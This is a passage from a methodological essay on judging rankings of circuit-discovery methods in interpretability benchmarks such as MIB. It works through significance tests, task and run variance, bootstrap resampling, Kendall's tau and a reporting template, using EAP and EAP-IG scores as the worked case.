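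The Nemenyi test also becomes stricter as a leaderboard grows. If A is always first and B always second, the test needs 11 tasks to distinguish them when three methods are ranked and 111 when eight are, even though the five extra methods provide no information about A and B. A team that only wants to compare its new method with the existing ones can use the Bonferroni–Dunn test, which lowers the critical value q from 3.031 to 2.690 for eight methods. García and Herrera (2008) describe more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs. No correction for multiple comparisons can bring the p-value of a sign test on n tasks below 2¹⁻ⁿ.

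In one example, Demšar compared four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 data sets. The Friedman test showed that the versions differed, but Demšar couldn't tell from the Nemenyi test which ones did. The largest gap in average rank was 1.18, and the critical difference was 1.25. When Demšar compared the other three only with the standard version, the critical difference fell to 1.16, and the best version was significantly better than the standard one. Researchers should therefore choose their comparisons before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever test produces a winner.

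### Variation between tasks and between runs

Suppose researchers run A and B on T tasks, S times each, and average A's lead. Let σ_task be the standard deviation of the true lead across similar tasks, and σ_run the standard deviation of the lead between runs on the same task. If the tasks and runs are independent, the standard error of the average lead is

SE = √((σ²_task + σ²_run ÷ S) ÷ T).

More runs per task reduce only the σ²_run term, while more tasks reduce both terms. If a claim covers only the benchmark's tasks, the σ²_task term drops out and the standard error is σ_run ÷ √(TS). The table uses made-up standard deviations of 0.10 between tasks and 0.03 between runs.

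| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error for similar tasks | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.0015 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.026 | 0.0075 |

With four tasks, going from one run per task to 100 barely changes the standard error for a claim about similar tasks. Using 16 tasks with one run each halves it, and takes 16 runs in total instead of 400. If A's average lead across four tasks with 100 runs each is 0.05, that lead is 33 standard errors above zero for a claim about these four tasks, but only one for a claim about similar tasks.

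In practice, researchers also have to estimate the variation between tasks from the same few tasks. With one run per task, a method would need a lead of about 0.17 to reach significance in a t-test on four tasks, compared with 0.056 on 16.

A new task may cost far more than another run, since someone has to write prompts and corrupted versions and check that the models can do it. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per task is

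S = (σ_run ÷ σ_task) × √(cost of a new task ÷ cost of a run).

With these standard deviations, three runs per task would be best even if a new task cost 100 times as much as a run.

All of this depends on the ratio of the two standard deviations. If they were swapped, 100 runs would reduce the standard error on four tasks from 0.052 to 0.016. MIB's main table has one figure per cell, so readers can't tell from it which standard deviation is larger for circuit methods.

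### How many runs one task needs

For a claim about one task, the number of runs depends on the gap δ that researchers want to detect and the standard deviation σ_d of the difference between the two methods' scores:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ_d ÷ δ)².

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance threshold of 0.05, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For example, with a standard deviation of 0.02, detecting a gap of 0.01 would take about 32 runs, and detecting a gap of 0.005 would take about 126.

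These figures assume paired runs, in which both methods use the same prompts and, where possible, the same seed. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the correlation between them is 0.92, their paired difference has a standard deviation of 0.02. With separate samples of prompts, the standard deviation of the difference would be 0.071, and detecting the gap of 0.01 would take about 393 runs of each method.

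What researchers change between runs also matters. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured sources of variation in five machine-learning problems, including image classification and sentiment prediction. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Researchers usually repeat an experiment by changing the network's random starting weights, but this generally caused less than half as much variance as resampling the data.

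Runs that share the same data are correlated, which limits what repetition can achieve. If V is the variance of one run and ρ is the average correlation between runs, the variance of an average over S runs is

V ÷ S + ρV × (S − 1) ÷ S.

This can't fall below ρV. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of runs is less precise than averaging two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar limit in their experiments. Averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in their starting weights was about as precise as averaging two independent runs, even on the problem where it helped most. When they varied everything except the tuning of the settings, the average was as precise as averaging between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the problem, with no extra computation. Training UGS with many seeds on one sample of prompts could have the same weakness.

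Bouthillier and colleagues suggest measuring how often method A beats method B in paired runs, instead of comparing averages. They call A better if the confidence interval for this share lies entirely above 50% and its upper end is above 75%. They calculate that 29 runs are enough to detect a true share of 75% with false positive and false negative rates of 5% each. In their simulations, judging by the gap in a single run produced a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the differences they considered meaningful. Their own test produced a false winner about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of those differences. One weakness of the test is that the 75% condition is easiest to meet with few runs, when the interval is wide.

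### Evidence from other areas of machine learning

Studies outside interpretability show how misleading a few runs can be. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine language models on three sets of maths problems with 20 random seeds each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds, and the most variation on AIME'24, which has only 30 problems. The upper figure is probably a range, because 30 problems answered independently can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. Even so, the gains reported for several newer training methods on AIME'24 were within the spread of the original model's scores.

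Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs. Even with ten independent runs per model, if the standard deviation is 5 points, a gap between two models would have to exceed about 4.4 points to be significant. More runs on the same problems also can't show whether a gain carries over to new ones. For example, models trained with reinforcement learning did markedly worse on the newer AIME'25 problems than on AIME'24.

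Peng (2025), in *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation*, compared two ways of resampling data for groups of decision trees, using 100 seeds where earlier work typically used three. Only 6 of the 57 comparisons of averages were significant at 0.05, and in 4 of those 6, three seeds would have suggested the opposite direction. The study shows that three seeds can suggest a consistent direction when there is little or no real difference. It doesn't show that three seeds usually give the wrong winner, because about three of the 57 comparisons would be significant by chance even if the methods were identical.

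The choice of tasks can matter as much. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, and ranked the models on every subset of tasks. Across the 70 subsets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top threes. The order was bound to change somewhat with so many models, some of which probably had similar scores.

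The same paper has a smaller example, with eleven models compared on Long Range Arena, a benchmark for long inputs. The model with the best overall score was not first on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list. They also show four rankings that each leave out one of these tasks, and a different model comes first in two of them.

Some tasks are more useful than others for ranking methods. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tested how well subsets of a benchmark's tasks reproduce its full ranking. Rankings from random subsets had a correlation with the full ranking as low as 0.54. Rankings from tasks of medium difficulty had an average correlation of 0.94 and never less than 0.87. For circuit methods, the equivalent would be to avoid tasks on which every method scores almost the same. But reproducing a benchmark's ranking with fewer tasks doesn't show that the ranking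 would hold on tasks outside the benchmark.

### Choosing tasks instead of sampling them

The calculations for similar tasks treat the benchmark's tasks as random draws from a larger population, but researchers choose them deliberately. A task for circuit discovery usually needs a model that can do it, a short answer and pairs of prompts that line up word by word. Tasks that meet these conditions may suit patching better than most of what language models do. Dehghani and colleagues argue that reviewers also push researchers towards familiar benchmarks, and that this can favour one kind of model. In GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, seven of the eight tasks involve comparing pieces of text, which suits models that can attend to both at once.

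This objection is correct, so a p-value for similar tasks is not a literal probability. But the objection doesn't support broad claims based on few tasks. If the tasks don't represent a population, the results apply only to the tasks in the benchmark.

Adding more tasks of the same kind also can't fix biased selection. If the choice of tasks raises A's estimated lead by an average of b, the typical error in that estimate is √(SE² + b²). With the made-up standard deviations used earlier and a b of 0.05, the error is 0.056 with 16 tasks and still 0.051 with 100.

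Choosing tasks deliberately can be better than sampling them at random if researchers pick tasks that differ from one another. Wins on IOI, arithmetic and ARC are stronger evidence that a method will work on other tasks than wins on three variants of IOI. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.25 in both cases, so readers have to judge how different the tasks are.

Another option is to define the population of tasks before choosing any. VTAB, a benchmark for image models, defines its score as expected performance over tasks that a person can solve by sight alone. Researchers who study circuits could write a generator of small programs, draw programs from it at random to serve as tasks, and compile each one into a transformer with tracr. The sign test and the standard errors would then apply as intended, but only to compiled models, and methods can rank differently on trained models.

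## How to report the stability of a ranking

Four tasks are too few to support a general ranking of circuit methods, but a paper can still show how much its ranking depends on the choices used to produce it. MIB's scores for three closely related methods are a good test case, because different methods rank first under different reasonable summaries of the same scores.

### Different winners from one table

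The three methods are EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations, all run with activations from corrupted prompts. Mueller and colleagues report a CMD, where lower is better, for each method in all eleven cells. For the mean rank, the best method in a cell gets 1 and the worst gets 3, and tied methods each get the average of the ranks they would occupy. Bold marks the winner in each row.

| Summary of CMD | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
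|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over eleven cells | 0.075 | **0.068** | 0.095 |
| Mean over four tasks, equal weights | 0.066 | **0.060** | 0.085 |
| Mean rank over eleven cells | 2.14 | 2.00 | **1.86** |
| Mean without the three ARC cells | 0.063 | 0.048 | **0.041** |

EAP-IG-activations is last by mean score, where lower is better, but first by mean rank. The two halves of ARC in Llama contribute 0.67 of the 1.04 total across its eleven scores. Its total on the other nine is slightly better than that of EAP-IG-inputs. A mean score therefore mostly reflects the tasks on which methods do badly.

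Mean ranks have the opposite weakness, because they ignore the size of a gap. On IOI in Gemma, EAP-IG-activations leads EAP-IG-inputs by 0.01 and ranks one place above it. On ARC (Challenge) in Llama, it trails by 0.15 but still ranks only one place below. Mean scores are more useful for choosing a method that never fails badly, and mean ranks for choosing the one that most often comes out ahead.

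Averaging over cells also gives IOI the most weight, because it has the most cells. Weighting the four tasks equally gives the same order here, but it might not for other methods.

The published scores are rounded to two decimals. Rounding is unlikely to change the order of the means, since the errors in eleven cells mostly cancel. It matters more for the ranks, because five cells contain ties. If a third decimal broke every tie in EAP's favour, its mean rank would improve from 2.14 to 1.82, which could put it first. The gaps in mean rank are also far below the critical difference, even if we treat all eleven cells as independent.

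### Results for every cell

These checks would be impossible if Mueller and colleagues had published only averages. A table of every cell, including the empty ones, lets readers choose their own weights and compare methods on the cells where each has a result.

Comparing methods by their averages can mislead when the averages cover different cells. In the results that Arad and colleagues compiled, EAP with optimal ablation has scores in only three cells, while EAP with average activations has scores in all eleven. Both have an average CMD of 0.19. But on the three cells they share, optimal ablation does better, averaging 0.19 compared with 0.23 (lower is better).

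Arad and colleagues also want methods compared on finer-grained distributions, to learn when and why each one succeeds. For IOI or subject-verb agreement, a report could list the results for each template in a separate row.

### Leaving out one task at a time

A leave-one-task-out analysis removes each task in turn and ranks the methods on the remaining tasks. The table shows the resulting rankings by mean CMD over cells, with both halves of ARC treated as one task.

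| Task left out | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | **0.083** | 0.093 | 0.137 |
| Arithmetic | 0.082 | **0.075** | 0.104 |
| Multiple choice | 0.074 | **0.059** | 0.099 |
| ARC | 0.063 | 0.048 | **0.041** |

Each of the three methods wins at least once. Weighting the tasks equally produces the same four winners, and using mean ranks also gives each method at least one win, so the choice of summary doesn't explain why the order is unstable.

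The same check works for models. Without Llama, the means are 0.072 for EAP, 0.045 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.038 for EAP-IG-activations. EAP-IG-activations then ranks first, even though the means still include Gemma's ARC cell. Its weakness may therefore be specific to ARC in Llama, so it would be too strong to write that "EAP-IG-activations does poorly on ARC".

A stable result would be weaker evidence than an unstable one, because each row uses three tasks and any two rows share two of them, so the rows tend to agree. An order that holds in all four rows could still fail on a fifth task.

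### Paired differences

Publishing the paired difference between two methods in every cell shows whether a lead comes from many cells or only one or two.

For example, in the 2025 shared task, Nikankin and colleagues compared the usual greedy way of building a circuit with an optimiser that also reserves a share of the circuit for positive edges. They chose that share separately for each cell, using the validation prompts. The table gives the greedy method's CMD minus the new method's, so a positive number means the new method did better.

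| Task and model | Validation prompts | Public test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.0041 | 0.0014 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0012 | 0.0004 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | −0.0026 | −0.0102 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0055 | 0.0026 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.0187 | −0.0027 |
| ARC (Easy), Gemma-2 | −0.0060 | 0.0007 |
| Average | 0.0035 | −0.0013 |

The new method wins four of the six cells on each set of prompts, but two cells change winner between the sets. On the test prompts, its average is slightly worse than the greedy method's because its one large loss outweighs its four small wins. A 95% t-interval for the average test difference runs from about −0.006 to 0.004, and even this interval assumes the six cells are independent. With scores rounded to two decimals, the test results would be five ties and one loss. Reporting more decimals turns ties into wins but adds no evidence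 that the wins would recur.

Tuning may explain part of the change. The largest gain on the validation prompts, 0.0187, is in a cell with only 50 such prompts, and a setting chosen on so few can overfit them. Nikankin and colleagues describe the optimiser's gains in faithfulness as modest.

A researcher can use a bootstrap to compute an interval for a single cell. They draw prompts with replacement, score both methods on the same draw and record the difference between their scores. After many draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

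One mistake is easy to make here. To filter out edges with unstable signs, Nikankin and colleagues take 10 bootstrap samples and compute each edge's interval as

mean ± 1.96 × σ ÷ √10,

where σ is the standard deviation between the samples. But σ already estimates the standard error, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about a third as wide as it should be. Drawing more samples would shrink the interval further without any new data. This may do little harm when the aim is only to filter edges. Applied to the scores of two methods, it would produce false winners.

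### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how well two orders agree. For k methods, count the pairs that both orders put the same way round (C) and the pairs that they put opposite ways round (D). If there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) ÷ (k(k − 1) ÷ 2).

The rank correlation between two rankings of the same methods is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed, and it averages 0 if they are unrelated. The two rankings can come from different tasks, models or ways of corrupting the prompts.

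Qwen has CMD scores for seven methods on both IOI and multiple choice, with no ties. From best to worst, the orders are:

| Place | IOI | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | EAP-IG-activations | EAP-IG-activations |
| 2 | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP |
| 3 | UGS | EAP-IG-inputs |
| 4 | EAP | NAP-IG |
| 5 | NAP-IG | UGS |
| 6 | Exact patching | Exact patching |
| 7 | IFR | IFR |

Seven methods form 21 pairs. The two tasks order 18 of these pairs the same way (C = 18) and three differently (D = 3), so τ = (18 − 3) ÷ 21 = 0.71. The three pairs that differ are EAP and EAP-IG-inputs, EAP and UGS, and UGS and NAP-IG. Only 76 of the 5,040 possible orders of seven methods would agree with the IOI order at least this well, so the rankings on the two tasks are clearly related.

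However, much of that agreement comes from exact patching and IFR, which are far behind on both tasks. Among EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG, one of the three pairs changes order and tau is only 0.33. A random order of three methods would agree at least that well half the time. Authors can raise tau by adding weak methods to the comparison, so they should name the methods they compared and list the pairs that changed order. Tau also gives a swap at the bottom the same weight as a swap at the top.

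Ties need a different denominator. A common version, tau-b, uses

τ_b = (C − D) ÷ √((P − T₁)(P − T₂)),

where P is the number of pairs and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each order. It has no value when all the methods tie on one task, as EAP and both versions of EAP-IG do on IOI in GPT-2 Small.

A benchmark could report one τ for each pair of corruption rules. If τ were near 1 for every pair, for example among rules that change one name, two names or all of them, readers could worry less about which rule the benchmark used.

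### How often each method takes each place

The same bootstrap can show how often each method comes first, second or third. For CMD, the researcher draws one set of test prompts and uses it for every method. The researcher then recalculates the average logit differences of the full model, the empty circuit and each method's circuits, and uses them to recompute the faithfulness curves, CMD scores and ranking. The share of 1,000 draws in which a method comes first is its bootstrap probability of rank 1.

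This needs results for individual prompts, which MIB's table doesn't include, but we can use the table for a cruder version that resamples the four tasks. There are 4⁴ = 256 equally likely ways to draw four tasks with replacement. If we average each method's CMD within each task, then over the tasks drawn, and split ties equally, EAP comes first in 36% of the draws, EAP-IG-inputs in 34% and EAP-IG-activations in 30%.

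These figures are rough. In 28 of the draws, EAP leads EAP-IG-inputs by less than 0.001, so using unrounded scores could move up to 11 percentage points from EAP's share to EAP-IG-inputs' share. Four tasks are also too few for a reliable bootstrap. Still, it would be hard to call any of the three methods the best based on these shares.

A method's bootstrap share is the fraction of bootstrap draws in which it comes first, not the probability that it is the best method. Even if two methods are equally good, in about a fifth of studies one of them will come first in at least 90% of the draws, because all the draws come from the same sample and reflect its chance differences.

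### Groups in place of places

When the data can't separate some of the methods, a ranking can put them in one group. The usual rule is to group two methods if the interval for their paired difference includes zero.

In the worked case, the 95% t-interval over the four task averages runs from −0.03 to 0.04 for EAP minus EAP-IG-inputs, from −0.07 to 0.12 for EAP-IG-activations minus EAP-IG-inputs, and from −0.10 to 0.14 for EAP-IG-activations minus EAP. All three intervals include zero, so the three methods form one group. NAP-IG falls outside the group because the intervals for its CMD minus each of theirs lie above zero. However, t-intervals are poorly suited to four uneven differences, and a sign test on four tasks can't separate any two methods at the usual threshold.

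Groups of methods that can't be told apart can overlap. Suppose methods A, B and C score 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09, where lower is better, and the smallest gap that can be detected is 0.03. A can't be told from B, nor B from C, but A is better than C. The report should list two groups, A with B and B with C. Putting B in only one group would imply a difference between B and the other method that wasn't detected.

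### The stability of the circuits themselves

Méloux and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a circuit also report how much it changes when the prompts are resampled. They suggest giving the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits and the coefficient of variation of the circuit error. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, but stress that a principled threshold needs wider discussion. For circuits that fall short, they recommend adding a caveat about the structure.

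Of the eight task-model pairs in the paper's own bootstrap experiment, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small passes, and its circuit is a single edge.

The index depends on circuit size, so the threshold is harder to reach for some circuits than for others. Two seven-edge circuits pass only if they are identical, while random circuits would pass if they each kept more than 89% of a model's parts. Méloux and colleagues note that the index also treats all edges as equally important, so it could miss a stable core whose minor edges keep changing.

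The coefficient of variation can also mislead, because it divides the standard deviation by the mean. The one-edge circuit never changes, yet its error has a coefficient of variation of 0.29, the highest of the eight. The circuits for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B overlap far less, at 0.39, but the coefficient for their error is only 0.08. This is mainly because the mean error is 0.08 for the one-edge circuit and 0.66 for IOI. The standard deviation is smaller for the one-edge circuit, at about 0.02 compared with 0.05, so authors should report standard deviations too.

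None of this measures the stability of a ranking. A method that always kept the first hundred edges in a model's list would have a perfect Jaccard index but would probably rank last on faithfulness.

Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to justify their settings, test how much the result depends on them and disclose any mechanism that appears only under particular ones. This advice applies directly to rankings, and Nikankin and colleagues' tests show why it is needed. On multiple choice in Qwen, filtering edges with 5, 10 and 15 bootstrap samples gave CPRs of 1.39, 1.25 and 1.08 on the validation prompts, while the greedy baseline scored 1.24. The filter therefore wins, roughly ties or loses depending on the number of bootstrap samples, which few readers would think to check.

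### What to spend computing time on

Researchers should almost always resample the test prompts, because it takes very little extra compute. If they save each prompt's logit difference for every circuit size, they can draw 1,000 bootstrap samples without running the model again.

Resampling the prompts used to find circuits takes more compute, because each resample requires a new search. Three methods in eleven cells require 33 searches. Repeating each search 10 times requires 330, and scoring nine circuit sizes from every search means testing 2,970 circuits. With 100 repeats, there are 3,300 searches and 29,700 circuits to test. This is probably feasible for EAP in small models, but not for exact patching.

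Increasing the repeats from 10 to 100 cuts the standard error of an average by about two-thirds. That helps only when the gap between methods is small, and a gap too small to detect with 10 repeats may not matter to anyone choosing a method. Ties are also a reason to compare running times. Arad and colleagues did not do this in the shared task but recommend it for future work. If CMD can't separate EAP from EAP-IG-activations, EAP may be the better choice because it needs much less compute.

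Additional corruptions are usually more informative than the last 90 repeats, because they vary something that repeats hold fixed. Using three corruption rules triples the number of searches. Scoring every circuit under all three rules requires nine times as many tests, but it separates the effect of changing the circuits from the effect of changing the scoring. If the budget allows only 30 searches, 10 repeats under each of three corruptions seem better than 30 under one, unless the claim is restricted to one corruption.

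Researchers can also save time by starting with the cells that determine the order. In the worked case, these are the two ARC cells in Llama. Repeating all three methods 10 times on both cells would take 60 searches and show whether EAP-IG-activations scores poorly again. Repeats on IOI in GPT-2 Small, where all three methods score 0.03, could hardly change the means.

Any rerun needs to include the old baselines. Nikankin and colleagues ran the greedy EAP-IG baseline themselves and got a CMD of 0.18 on multiple choice in Qwen, while Mueller and colleagues report 0.08 and 0.05 for the two versions of EAP-IG. This difference of at least 0.10 between nominally similar methods is much larger than most of the gaps that papers report as improvements.

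### A reporting template

The template below fits in half a page. The right-hand column gives the entries for the three methods and is blank where the published table leaves out the information.

| Item | Worked case |
|---|---|
| Claim | Which of EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations has the lowest CMD on MIB's tasks |
| Tasks and models | Four tasks and four models, in eleven of the possible cells |
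| Corruption distribution | MIB's fixed corrupted prompts, used both to find and to score circuits; on IOI, a third person hands over the object. No other corruption tested |
| Prompts and runs | From 50 test prompts (multiple choice) to 1,188 (ARC Easy); one published score per cell |
| Settings | Five steps for both versions of EAP-IG |
| Mean CMD, equal task weights | EAP 0.066, EAP-IG-inputs 0.060, EAP-IG-activations 0.085 |
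| Mean rank over cells | EAP 2.14, EAP-IG-inputs 2.00, EAP-IG-activations 1.86 |
| Winner with one task left out | EAP without IOI; EAP-IG-inputs without arithmetic or multiple choice; EAP-IG-activations without ARC |
| Kendall's tau | 0.33 between IOI and multiple choice in Qwen, for these three methods; unknown between corruptions |
| Share of first places, resampling tasks | EAP 36%, EAP-IG-inputs 34%, EAP-IG-activations 30% |
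| Share of first places, resampling prompts | Unknown; needs scores for individual prompts |
| Groups | All three methods in one group |

An abstract can report a ranking's stability in a sentence or two: "On MIB's four tasks, with its fixed corrupted prompts, CMD does not separate EAP from either version of EAP-IG. Each of the three methods ranks first when a different task is left out."
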